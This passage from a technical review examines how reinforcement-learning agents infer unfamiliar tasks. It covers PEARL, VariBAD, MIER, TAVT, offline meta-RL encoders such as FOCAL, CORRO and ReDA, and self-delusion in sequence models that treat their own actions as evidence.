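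More accurate identification would not have closed the gap. Kalanther and colleagues revealed the true level partway through a chase and switched to the matching policy. The later they switched, the worse the result, until it fell below that of the reward-trained system. Each policy had learned to chase from the usual starting positions, so after other policies had moved the pursuers elsewhere, it was no longer the best one to continue with, even against the opponent it had been trained for. Bayesian Policy Reuse avoids this problem by running one policy per episode. It also weighs each policy's expected reward across all the types, which no system tested by Kalanther and colleagues did. Their result counts most clearly against running the policy for the single most likely task.

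*SRSA* (2025) similarly chooses a stored policy for robots that assemble parts. Once its library holds 40 or more policies, it picks the one it predicts will transfer best to the new part, then trains it further. As the library grew from 10 to 100 policies, this consistently took less training than an earlier method. The further training lets the robot improve on a poor first choice, though this takes extra time.

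*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026), by contrast, allows no trials on the new task. The system matches a written description of the task to descriptions of stored policies, then combines the best candidates using only saved data. In small grid worlds where only immediate rewards counted, this performed nearly as well as training from scratch and was much faster, but it did worse when the agent had to plan ahead. A behavior missing from the retrieved policies can't be recovered later, and without feedback from the task, the system can't detect that its retrieval went wrong.

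Agents built on language models now have libraries too, in the form of "skills", which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. Their typical error is to use none of them. *Skill-Use* (2026) gave agents between 1 and 30 skills and found that this error accounted for most failures in larger libraries. Choosing the wrong skill was rare and happened mainly when descriptions were broad and overlapped. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern, and hiding the irrelevant descriptions largely restored the use of skills. The golfer has to pick one of its clubs, so an unfamiliar hole always produces a wrong identification. A language model can ignore its library and improvise, which prevents some confident mistakes but also means that it often fails to recognize a task for which it has good instructions.

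## Simulated robots outside their training tasks: PEARL and VariBAD

A policy library becomes impractical when tasks vary continuously. A simulated cheetah that may have to run at any speed up to 3 meters per second would need a stored policy for every speed. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains one agent across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. PEARL and VariBAD, two widely used systems of this kind, use a single policy network for every task. The policy receives a short list of numbers describing the current task, which a second network, the task encoder, computes from the agent's recent experience. Both networks learned the encoding from the training tasks alone, so the agent is still tied to a closed task set even though the numbers can take any value.

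### PEARL

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEARL, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls a landmark. Its encoder reads one transition at a time, meaning a state, an action, the reward and the next state. For each transition c, it outputs a normal distribution Ψ over the task description z. The agent's belief is the rescaled product of these distributions:

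q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × Ψ(z | c₂) × … × Ψ(z | c_N)

A product of normal distributions is itself normal. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the sum of the factors' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. Every transition therefore narrows the belief, even if it conflicts with the others. Suppose one transition points to z = −3 and another to z = 3, each with a variance of 1. The product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, exactly as if both had pointed to 0. Before rescaling, the area under the product is about 8,100 times smaller when the transitions conflict, but rescaling removes this evidence of the conflict, as it did for the golfer's improbable shots. The encoder could avoid the problem by giving strange transitions a very large variance, but it would have to learn this in training.

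At the start of a new task, PEARL draws z from a standard normal distribution and follows the policy π(a | s, z) for a whole episode. It then adds the episode's transitions to the encoder's input, draws a new z from the updated belief, and repeats. Researchers usually call this posterior sampling or Thompson sampling, and it is the same idea as belief sampling in Bayesian Policy Reuse.

PEARL also trains a critic, Q(s, a, z), which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the encoder learns by minimizing this loss over the training tasks:

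[Q(s, a, z) − (r + V(s′, z))]² + β D(q(z | c) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the critic's error, the gap between its estimate and the sum of the reward received and the estimated value V of the next state. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and a standard normal distribution, weighted by β. It discourages the encoder from putting more information into z than the critic needs. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, but this worked less well. PEARL therefore doesn't explicitly predict what should happen in the inferred task, so an engineer can't compare such a prediction with what did happen.

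On six families of simulated locomotion tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods. On five of the six families, its final performance was also 50 to 100 percent better. The test tasks came from the same ranges as the training tasks.

### VariBAD

PEARL's policy receives one sampled task description and no information about the encoder's uncertainty. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the policy the whole belief about the task. The policy is π(a | s, q(m | τ)), where q(m | τ) is the belief, m is the task description and τ is everything the agent has observed so far. In practice, the policy receives the means and variances of a normal distribution, so it can learn to explore when the variances are large and stop when they are small.

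A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, updates this belief after every observation. During training, a decoder tries to predict the whole trajectory from m, including states and rewards still to come. At each time t, the encoder and decoder maximize

E[log p(whole trajectory | m)] − D(q(m | τₜ) ‖ q(m | τₜ₋₁))

The first term encourages accurate prediction, and the second penalizes changes in the belief that don't improve prediction enough to justify them. The policy is trained separately to maximize total reward, including what it gains or loses while still identifying the task, so it learns to gather information only when doing so is likely to increase total reward in the time left.

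Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent earned 1 point per step on the goal and lost 0.1 per step anywhere else. It searched systematically, and the decoder's predicted chance of reward fell to zero for each cell the agent had visited. When the agent found the goal, the variances of its belief about the task dropped close to zero. From the third episode it performed as well as an agent that knew the goal's position, while posterior sampling needed six episodes.

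### Searching a semicircle

In one of Rakelly and colleagues' tests, a simulated point robot must find a target hidden on a semicircle and earns a reward only when it comes close. Humplik and colleagues compared PEARL with their own agent on this task. Their agent's policy also receives a representation of the full belief. PEARL tried one point on the arc in each episode and, if it found nothing, tried another in the next. The belief-tracking agent swept along as much of the arc as it could in one episode, skipped the searched part in the next, and found the target much faster.

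The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Humplik and colleagues had trained their belief network on the true target positions. But committing to one guess per episode would be slow even if the agent updated its belief perfectly. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of ten stretches of the arc. An agent that checks one new stretch per episode needs 5.5 episodes on average to find it, while an agent that passes through five new stretches per episode needs 1.5.

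PEARL's commitment to a guess wastes time here but causes no lasting error, since an empty spot on the arc is clear evidence against the guess. Sampling a guess also worked better than always acting on a single best estimate. When Rakelly and colleagues tried a version of PEARL whose encoder output one value of z instead of a distribution, it couldn't solve the task because it had no way to try different hypotheses. In Humplik and colleagues' comparison, acting on the whole belief worked better than committing to a guess sampled from it.

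PEARL can also run into trouble because it represents its belief about the task as a normal distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak, so it represents two distinct possibilities poorly and may put most of its probability between them. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of blending on a simulated cheetah that faced four different kinds of task. PEARL often produced averaged behavior and adapted poorly to task settings far from most of those it had trained on.

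### The cost of a wrong prior

On the semicircle, the target was always somewhere that training had taught PEARL to look. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much a posterior-sampling agent can lose when its prior is wrong. Let P be the true distribution of tasks and P′ the agent's prior. The difference in average total reward between an agent that uses P and one that uses P′ is at most

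2 × H² × TV(P, P′) × B

Here H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. TV is the total variation distance, the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The proof first shows that the two agents' beliefs, averaged over what the agents might have seen, differ at each step by at most twice the distance between the priors. The chance that the wrong prior leads to different actions within H steps is therefore at most 2H × TV. A run in which the actions differ can lose at most B per step, or BH in total, and multiplying this loss by the chance of a difference gives the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so the dependence on H² is unavoidable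 in general.

The theorem assumes that the agent updates its belief exactly and draws a new task at every step, and PEARL does neither. The main result also concerns bandit problems, where each action has a fixed average reward and there is no changing state, though Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to POMDPs.

Their result is reassuring when the prior is slightly wrong about how common each known task is, but it guarantees little when the prior omits tasks. No agent can lose more than BH, so the bound is uninformative once TV reaches 1/(2H). Episodes in Rakelly and colleagues' locomotion tests last 200 steps, so the threshold there is 0.0025, and the bound allows the largest possible loss if just one task in 400 lies outside the prior. If every task lies outside it, TV is 1.

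### Why an encoder can stay confident

It would help if the encoder at least became uncertain on an unfamiliar task, but its training gives it no reason to. de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, write the training of such encoders as maximizing an average over histories h of past observations:

E[ L(q(h), h) ], with h drawn from the training distribution

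L measures how good the belief q(h) is for history h. A history that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average, so the encoder can output any belief for it, wide or narrow, without affecting its score. Its output for such a history depends on how the network extrapolates.

Even a perfectly trained encoder can be confidently wrong about a task outside the training range, because it has learned the correct belief for tasks within that range. Suppose a simulated cheetah has trained on target speeds between 0 and 1.5 meters per second, and its penalty at each step is the gap between its actual and target speeds, plus a little noise. If the target is now 3 and the cheetah runs at 1.5, its penalty is about 1.5. Within the training range, only a target of 0 would produce that penalty, so the belief narrows to 0 and the cheetah slows down.

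At that point, a target of 0 predicts the penalty perfectly, so nothing in the data looks unusual. The contradiction appears only when the cheetah slows down and its penalty grows. At a standstill the penalty is 3, twice as large as any training task could produce. The belief then shifts to the opposite end of the range, 1.5, because that is now the closest known target, and the cheetah never considers 3.

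De Vries and colleagues also found overconfidence in trained agents that infer the task with a recurrent network and keep a single estimate instead of a distribution. They added a distribution afterwards, calculating its width from how sensitive the network's output was to its memory. The distributions were narrow, but they kept shifting as more data arrived, and a belief that keeps shifting should be wide. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with the correct belief, because the measurement depends on an approximate model of what the network represents.

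### Faster speeds and reversed joints

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) tested simulated robots on tasks outside their training ranges. In the harder of two speed tests, a cheetah trained on targets of 0 to 1.5 meters per second had to run at 2.5 to 3. A four-legged "ant" trained to walk in directions covering three quarters of a circle had to walk in directions from the remaining quarter. In other tests, the researchers reversed the controls of several joints, always including one that had worked normally throughout training.

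Encoder-based inference adapted efficiently to familiar tasks but not to tasks outside the training range. Every method did worse as the tasks moved further from that range, but MIER, the researchers' own method, did consistently better than PEARL on the speed and direction tests.

MIER has no encoder. It trains a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a task description φ. On a new task, it starts from a stored value of φ and improves it by gradient descent:

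φ_new = φ − α ∇_φ E[ −log p(s′, r | s, a, φ) ]

Each step changes φ to reduce the model's prediction error on transitions from the new task, and α sets the step size. Gradient descent can continue until the predictions fit, whereas an encoder computes its output in one pass, even if the result is poor. In the speed tests, MIER used 200 transitions and took 10 steps on φ alone, then 100 on the whole model.

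A better φ may still not help the policy, which has never received such a value as input. Zintgraf and colleagues had warned that on unfamiliar tasks, VariBAD's inference would be wrong and its policy would be unable to use the changed belief. MIER addresses the second problem by relabeling old experience. The policy chooses an action in each of the states saved from the training tasks, and the model predicts the next state and reward under the new task. The policy then continues training on the results. Each prediction covers only one step from a real state, so errors don't build up.

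On the ant with reversed joints, MIER without relabeling did about as well as PEARL, and it outperformed PEARL only with relabeling. Identifying the task better was evidently not enough, because the agent also had to learn new behavior.

MIER also has a check that Bayes' rule lacks: it sets aside a fifth of the new transitions and generates training data only if the model predicts them well enough. This can stop the policy from training on a model that fits badly, but it can't correct for uninformative data. If all the transitions in the earlier example came from running at 1.5 meters per second, a target of 0 would pass the check. MIER must also keep its old training data and continue training after deployment, which a robot with little time or computing power may be unable to do.

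### Training on invented tasks

A designer can instead try to widen the training range in advance. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, do this by blending known tasks. They first train the encoder so that the distance between two task descriptions matches how different the tasks are:

d(i, j) = E[ |Rᵢ(s, a) − Rⱼ(s, a)| + η W₂(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) ]

The first part compares the rewards that two tasks give for the same action. W₂ measures the distance between their distributions of next states, and η sets the weight of that distance. The method then mixes the descriptions of several training tasks, using weights that add up to 1. Some weights can be negative, so a mixture may lie somewhat outside the training range. A decoder generates rewards and next states for the mixture, and the policy trains on them as if they came from a real task. Further loss terms make the generated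 experience resemble real experience and train the encoder to recover the mixed description from it.

Kim and colleagues compared this method, TAVT, with eight others on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a hidden goal or push an object to it. In the "outside" columns below, the agents trained on goals from an inner region and were tested on goals outside it. The numbers are average success rates over five runs.

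| System | How it adapts | Reach, familiar | Reach, outside | Push, familiar | Push, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Gradient steps on the policy | 97% | 48% | 94% | 55% |
| RL² | Recurrent network that infers and acts | 95% | 73% | 98% | 38% |
| VariBAD | Belief as input to the policy | 73% | 82% | 88% | 65% |
| LDM | VariBAD with simpler blended tasks | 76% | 79% | 83% | 72% |
| PEARL | Sampled task description | 48% | 48% | 61% | 55% |
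| CCM | PEARL with an encoder trained to separate tasks | 65% | 81% | 18% | 15% |
| Amago | Transformer network | 71% | 43% | 87% | 83% |
| MIER | Model fitted by gradient descent | 61% | 65% | 59% | 61% |
| TAVT | Training on blended tasks | 98% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

TAVT scored well above the other methods, but the other results don't consistently show encoders failing on unfamiliar tasks and gradient descent succeeding. PEARL did no better on familiar reaching goals than on unfamiliar ones, so its low score on the unfamiliar goals is not evidence of misidentification. RL² and MAML dropped most clearly, and MAML adapts by gradient descent. MIER performed about the same inside and outside its training region, but was mediocre in both. VariBAD's apparent improvement on unfamiliar reaching goals is smaller than the variation between runs.

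In most of Kim and colleagues' other tests, agents faced tasks that fell in gaps within the training range. In one, a cheetah trained on target speeds below 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5 meters per second, then faced speeds in between. TAVT did almost as well as a version that had also trained on the test speeds. It also did better than the other methods when an ant trained on only two directions, at right angles to each other, had to walk in directions between and beyond them. Blending should work best for quantities that already vary in training, such as speed, direction or body mass. Mixing training tasks is unlikely to reverse a joint that never reversed in any of them.

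### Agents that fit the reward directly

In November 2026, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, combined ordinary meta-reinforcement learning with a behavior foundation model, an agent that learns to pursue many possible objectives without receiving rewards in training. Such an agent represents each objective as a weighted sum of learned features f(s) of the state. It identifies a new objective by choosing the weights z that best fit the rewards it has received so far:

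z* = the value of z that minimizes Σ (rᵢ − f(sᵢ) · z)²

Like MIER, it fits the new data directly instead of relying on how an encoder has learned to respond to them. The hybrid, MetaBFM, can act on this fit or follow rewards like an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent.

One test required agents to reach a hidden goal while a wind blew them off course. The training tasks covered every wind direction but had no goals in the upper-left quadrant. When the goal was there, MetaBFM with fitted weights did much better than the ordinary agent. MetaBFM kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although it had trained on sequences of only three episodes.

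In another test, the agents trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated two-legged walker and were rewarded only for walking forward. Grigsby and colleagues then rewarded them for walking backward, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The ordinary agent failed to follow these new rewards, even though it received them at every step. MetaBFM adapted to all three, but its fitted mode was noticeably worse than the ordinary agent at walking forward.

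Fitting the reward can't give the agent a skill it lacks. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, MetaBFM trained on 45 tasks and failed on all five held-out tasks in both modes. When the researchers instead asked it to move to hidden positions it had already reached while exploring, the fitted mode worked across all 50 environments, while the reward-following mode stayed near chance.

Two settings control when MetaBFM uses each mode, and Grigsby and colleagues set them at test time. A deployed agent would need some way to recognize that its task is unfamiliar before it could choose the fitted mode itself.

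## Task encoders that recognize who collected the data

The simulated robots in these tests learned by acting in their training tasks. Where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, as in medicine, a designer may have only recordings of earlier behavior. Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on such recordings from many tasks. The recordings for each task usually come from a separate policy trained on that task alone, which researchers call the task's behavior policy.

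A task encoder can then learn to recognize the behavior policies instead of the tasks. This works on the recorded data but can fail once the agent collects its own, even on a task it has trained on. The encoder can misidentify the task even when the new data contains ample evidence for the right one.

### Two target speeds

Suppose a simulated cheetah has two training tasks, running at 1 meter per second and at 3 meters per second. As before, its penalty at each step is the gap between its speed and the target. An expert at each task has recorded many 200-step runs, each starting from a standstill and reaching the target speed within a few steps.

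The encoder learns to identify which task a run came from. Average speed is about 1 in every slow run and nearly 3 in every fast one, so an encoder that uses only speed makes no mistakes. Rewards are less obviously useful, since both experts lose almost no reward once they reach their targets.

The agent then faces the fast task. A few steps after the start, it is moving at 1 meter per second and losing 2 points a step. Each loss is evidence of the fast task, but the encoder has never learned to use it and infers the slow task from the low speed. The policy therefore holds that speed, so every later step resembles the slow expert's, and the agent loses about 400 points over the run.

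In the exact belief update given earlier, the agent's choice of action cancels, because the agent doesn't know its task. A behavior policy, by contrast, has trained for its task. For a single recorded transition, the probability that it came from task i is therefore

P(i | s, a, r, s′) ∝ p(i) × dᵢ(s, a) × Pᵢ(r, s′ | s, a)

where dᵢ(s, a) is how often state s and action a occur together in that task's recordings. An encoder that sorts recordings perfectly will use dᵢ, but this factor is misleading once another policy chooses the actions.

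Suppose steps like the agent's, at about 1 meter per second, are 50 times as common in the slow recordings as in the fast ones. If rewards carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a loss of 2 points at that speed is about 3,000 times as probable under the fast task as under the slow one. An encoder that combined these two ratios correctly would favor the fast task by about 60 to 1. But if the experts had started recording only after reaching their targets, dᵢ for the fast task would be zero at this speed, and even a perfectly trained encoder would assign the slow task a probability of 1, whatever the reward.

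### Recordings that can't tell tasks apart

In *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021) describe MDP ambiguity, a problem that no encoder can solve. For example, one recording shows a robot earning a reward at a blue circle, and another shows it earning a reward at a yellow circle. The recordings may come from two tasks that each reward one circle, or from a single task that rewards both. Recordings are ambiguous if a single Markov decision process, run with two different policies, could have produced the data for two of the tasks.

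Dorfman and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if, for every pair of tasks, the two sets of recordings share some state and action at which the tasks differ in their reward or in what happens next. The cheetah's recordings meet this condition because both experts accelerate through 0.5 meters per second, where one loses 0.5 points and the other loses 2.5. Without those first steps, a single task that rewarded both 1 and 3 meters per second would explain both sets of recordings.

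Ambiguity is therefore a flaw in the recordings, whereas an encoder can confuse the behavior policy with the task even when the recordings are good enough to identify the task. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) similarly treats ambiguity and the shift from recorded data to the agent's own data as "orthogonal" challenges. A better training method can address only the encoder's confusion, because resolving ambiguity requires different data or outside knowledge of the tasks.

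An earlier version of Dorfman and colleagues' paper, *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), proposes two remedies. In one of them, policy replaying, the designer collects each run in a task with a policy drawn at random from all the behavior policies. The choice of policy controlling the cheetah then no longer depends on the task. This requires new data, so it suits designers who are still planning their recordings.

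The other remedy, reward relabeling, works on existing recordings if the tasks differ only in their rewards and the designer knows the reward functions. The designer copies a run from one task and replaces its rewards with those another task would have given. For example, if the slow expert's run is rescored for the fast task, the copy shows a cheetah moving at 1 meter per second and losing 2 points a step. With enough such copies, both speeds are equally common under both tasks, so the encoder has to use the rewards to tell the tasks apart. Relabeling this way doesn't work for tasks that differ in how the environment responds, because a different response would have changed the rest of the run.

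### FOCAL

Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, train an encoder without knowing the reward functions. It turns a batch of transitions into a point q, and training minimizes a loss for each pair of batches:

- same task: |qᵢ − qⱼ|²
- different tasks: β / (|qᵢ − qⱼ|ⁿ + ε)

The first expression pulls together batches from the same task. The second pushes apart batches from different tasks, most strongly when they are close. The power n is 1 or 2, β weights the second expression, and ε prevents division by zero.

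FOCAL's encoder gives a single point with no measure of uncertainty. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that no two tasks give both the same reward and the same next state for the same state and action, so any single transition identifies the task. This is a strong assumption, and even the two-speed example violates it, since a cheetah running at 2 meters per second loses 1 point a step under either target.

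Even when the assumption holds, it guarantees only that the encoder could identify the task from rewards and next states. The loss depends on whether batches from different tasks end up apart, regardless of which feature separates them, and speed would do. Li and colleagues recognize that their encoder can overfit in this way when experts made the recordings. (They call this problem "MDP ambiguity" too, so the term has two meanings in this literature.)

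One experiment tested the effect on a point robot that earns a reward only near a hidden goal. An agent trained on expert recordings scored 8.16 when its evidence about the test task also came from expert runs, but 4.43 when that evidence came from a random policy. An agent trained on recordings of middling quality dropped less, from 8.44 with evidence like its training data to 6.76 with random evidence. Random runs may contain less information about the goal, but that would affect both agents, so the expert-trained agent's larger drop probably reflects what its encoder had learned. More varied recordings seem to help.

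### CORRO

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Yuan and Lu, 2022) presents CORRO, a method designed to remove the influence of the behavior policy. Its encoder first describes each transition separately, because a single transition reveals less about the behavior policy than a whole run does. A second network then combines the descriptions into a weighted average.

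To train the first network, CORRO takes a transition x and another transition x′ from the same task. It also makes altered copies x* that keep the state and action of x but have a reward and next state that another task might have produced. With z, z′ and z* as their descriptions, and S as a measure of similarity, training maximizes

log [ e^S(z, z′) / ( e^S(z, z′) + Σ e^S(z, z*) ) ]

The encoder scores well if z is closer to z′ than to the descriptions of the altered copies. An encoder that used only speed would describe x and its copies identically, which is the worst possible result. To score well, the encoder has to use the reward or the next state.

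Realistic copies are difficult to make without access to the other tasks. Yuan and Lu use either a generative model trained on the recordings of all tasks together, or random noise added to the reward. The generative model needs recordings that overlap. In a navigation task where each behavior policy headed in its own direction, the model mostly reproduced the original transition, and the agent did no better than a random policy. Adding noise worked well there, but it suits only tasks that differ in their rewards.

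The main test uses Half-Cheetah-Vel, a benchmark version of the cheetah example with targets from 0 to 3 meters per second and a small penalty for effort. Before each trial, the agent receives one recorded run from the test task as evidence. In the familiar condition, the run comes from a policy trained for that same target, so an agent could do well just by copying the speed it observes. In the other condition, the run comes from a policy trained for an arbitrary task. The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better.

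| System | Run from the task's own policy | Run from an arbitrary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 |
| Encoder trained on the true targets | −31.6 | −32.1 |

The last row shows that the runs from arbitrary policies contained enough evidence to identify the target. Offline PEARL and FOCAL probably did worse than they would have without trying to infer the target. An agent that always ran at 1.5 meters per second would miss the target by 0.75 on average and lose 150 points over 200 steps. Judging by the scores in the familiar condition, it might lose another 30 to effort and acceleration.

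CORRO did much better, mostly because it encodes transitions one at a time. A version without the altered copies, which compared ordinary transitions from different tasks without matching their states and actions, scored −97.6. FOCAL with CORRO's loss, but still encoding whole runs, scored −208.2. Yuan and Lu also tried making the copies with a separate model of each task, which amounts to relabeling with learned rewards and dynamics. That scored −245.3 because the models were inaccurate for states and actions missing from their own task's recordings.

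All the systems did well on this benchmark when a random policy collected the evidence, with returns between −35 and −43. The recordings covered each behavior policy's whole training, which presumably began with near-random movement. If so, the encoders were trained on similar behavior under every target and had to learn to use the rewards to tell the targets apart. The most dangerous evidence seems to come from a policy that is competent at a different task. Where random actions are safe, these results suggest collecting the evidence with a random policy as a simple precaution at deployment.

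### Data designed to confuse the encoder

CORRO's recordings came from many stages of each policy's training. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where only a few policies supply the data. In its simplest example, an agent balances a pendulum under normal or double gravity. The training data came from a fairly good policy under normal gravity and a weaker one under double gravity. When a weak policy then collected the evidence under normal gravity, the methods compared with the paper's own performed poorly, and their encoders placed that evidence too close to the double-gravity data. The encoders had partly learned to treat poor balancing as a sign of strong gravity.

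The remedy, ReDA, trains a model of each task's dynamics from the recordings, then runs an adversarial policy inside these models and rewards it for producing runs that are hard for the encoder to assign to the right task. The encoder trains on those runs, the adversary searches for new ones, and the cycle repeats. To keep the data useful, the adversary's reward also includes a penalty where the learned models are uncertain and a bonus for progress on the task.

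Jia and colleagues tested this on 21 sets of walking and running tasks that differed in gravity or joint damping, with recordings from one, three or five stages of training. When the evidence came from policies absent from the training data, ReDA averaged 2,845 points, FOCAL 2,042 and CORRO 1,822. ReDA scored highest on 20 of the 21 sets, though sometimes by a small margin. When the agent collected its own evidence, which is closer to an actual deployment, ReDA averaged 3,073, FOCAL 2,232 and CORRO 2,315. CORRO's poor results in these tests suggest that its earlier success depended partly on varied recordings.

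Much of ReDA's gain comes from simply having more data. On the six sets that used a two-legged walker, the average score was 1,557 without the learned models, 1,881 with random actions taken inside them and 2,310 with the adversary. The method assumes that the models remain accurate for behavior that nobody recorded, but in Yuan and Lu's experiment, separately learned models were inaccurate for such behavior. The penalty for uncertainty reduces this risk but also keeps the adversary close to the recorded data. ReDA covers only tasks that differ in their dynamics, and Jia and colleagues leave differences in reward to relabeling.

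### Predicting several steps ahead

Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder together with a predictive model. The model receives the task description z, the actions and a compressed version of the current state, and it predicts the rewards and compressed states over the next five steps. Because the model already receives the state and actions, z reduces its error only by adding information about how the task responds to them.

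This encourages the encoder to ignore the behavior policy, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the data. If the cheetah's experts had recorded only at their target speeds, a model could predict a loss of zero at both speeds without any task description. The recordings in Nakhaei and colleagues' experiments were much more varied, with 1,000 runs per task ranging from random behavior to near-expert performance.

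At test time, the agent started with a blank task description and updated it using its own transitions. On a cheetah-speed benchmark, the new method combined with a contrastive loss averaged 764 points, compared with 516 for FOCAL and 576 for CSRO, which penalizes the encoder when states and actions alone predict its description. The new method's policy also acts on the compressed states, so better task inference may not explain the whole gain. On five robot-arm environments that differed from the ten in training, the new method succeeded only 15 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for FOCAL.

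Nakhaei and colleagues also calculate how much an inference error can matter. Their theorem limits the gap between the total reward a policy really earns and the total that the model predicts for it:

gap ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward, ε_P is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. Both ε_R and ε_P are sums of three parts, caused by compressing the state, by the model's inaccuracy, and by using z in place of the true task.

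With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the bound multiplies reward errors by 100. If the cheetah runs at 1 meter per second and the encoder mistakes the fast task for the slow one, the model's predicted reward is 2 points too high at every step, and the gap is 200. The bound multiplies dynamics errors by much more, 9,900 R_max. No gap can exceed 200 R_max, and the bound reaches that level when ε_P is about 0.02, out of a maximum of 2. For tasks that differ in their dynamics, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing unless inference is nearly perfect.

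Nakhaei and colleagues estimated the three parts by training extra networks that received the true task. The error from task inference was the largest in most experiments, but they measured typical errors, while the theorem concerns the worst case. The theorem takes the size of the inference error as given. The bound is useful only if z predicts nearly as well as the true task label after any history the agent might collect, including one that resembles an expert's history on another task.

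## Agents that take their own actions as evidence

An encoder that has learned to recognize experts' behavior may misread data from any other policy. A similar error affects models that imitate experts directly, even those that predict their training data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this error self-delusion. It arises in sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The sequence can be text, as in a language model, or a robot's observations and actions. Researchers train such a model on recordings of experts, then let it act by sampling from its predictions of what an expert would do next.

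The experts knew their task, so their actions are evidence of what it was. The model learns to infer the task from these actions. It then does the same with its own actions, although it chose them without having identified the task.

### Observing an action and choosing one

Suppose tasks A and B are equally likely, and an expert goes left with probability 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B. A model that is shown the expert going left should raise its probability for A from 0.5 to 0.9. After a second "left", the odds should be 81 to 1 in favor of A, or a probability of about 0.988.

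Now the model acts in the expert's place. It starts by predicting "left" with probability 0.5. If it goes left, its belief in A should stay at 0.5, because it was equally likely to go left in either task. But every "left" in its training data came from an expert, so it treats its own move as an expert's and its belief rises to 0.9. It then goes left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, its belief rises to 0.988, though neither move was evidence about the task.

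With θ for the task, a for an action and o for the observation that follows, the two beliefs are:

- after observing an expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- after choosing the action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the agent set the action itself, without access to θ. Like the exact belief update given earlier, the second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen that action.

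If the model receives no informative observations, its moves follow the same distribution as those in a randomly chosen expert recording. Half of its runs will look like an expert performing task A and half like an expert performing task B, whichever task it faces. In nearly every long run, it will also become almost certain that it has identified the task correctly.

Ortega and colleagues used a simulated gambling game with five levers to test what happens when a model counts its own choices as evidence. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best lever picks it 60 percent of the time. An exact probabilistic model of this expert played 20 rounds without being told which lever was best, three times counting its own choices as evidence and three times learning only from the payouts. When it counted its own choices, it settled on the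 best lever in one run and on a wrong lever in the other two. In one of those two, it picked the same wrong lever in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that lever paid out only five times. When it learned only from the payouts, it tried more levers at first and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs.

The argument rests on the mathematics, and the six short runs only illustrate it. Ortega and colleagues note that the error becomes negligible when observations clearly identify the task, because the expert's actions then add almost no information about it.

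### Counterfactual teaching

The proposed remedy, counterfactual teaching, puts the model's own actions into its training histories. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. An expert who knows the task then reveals what they would have done at that point. The model's loss is −log P(expert's action), which is low when the model gave that action a high probability. The history includes the model's action but not the expert's.

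The model chose every action in such a history without knowing the task. If it treats those actions as evidence, it will predict the expert's next choice less accurately, so training discourages this. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes this loss learns to act on the correct belief. They did not test the method experimentally, since the gambling runs used exact formulas for both beliefs.

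Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings can't replace the expert. If the model goes left where the recorded expert went right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with "left" may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of how to learn from recordings alone.

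### When feedback corrects the error

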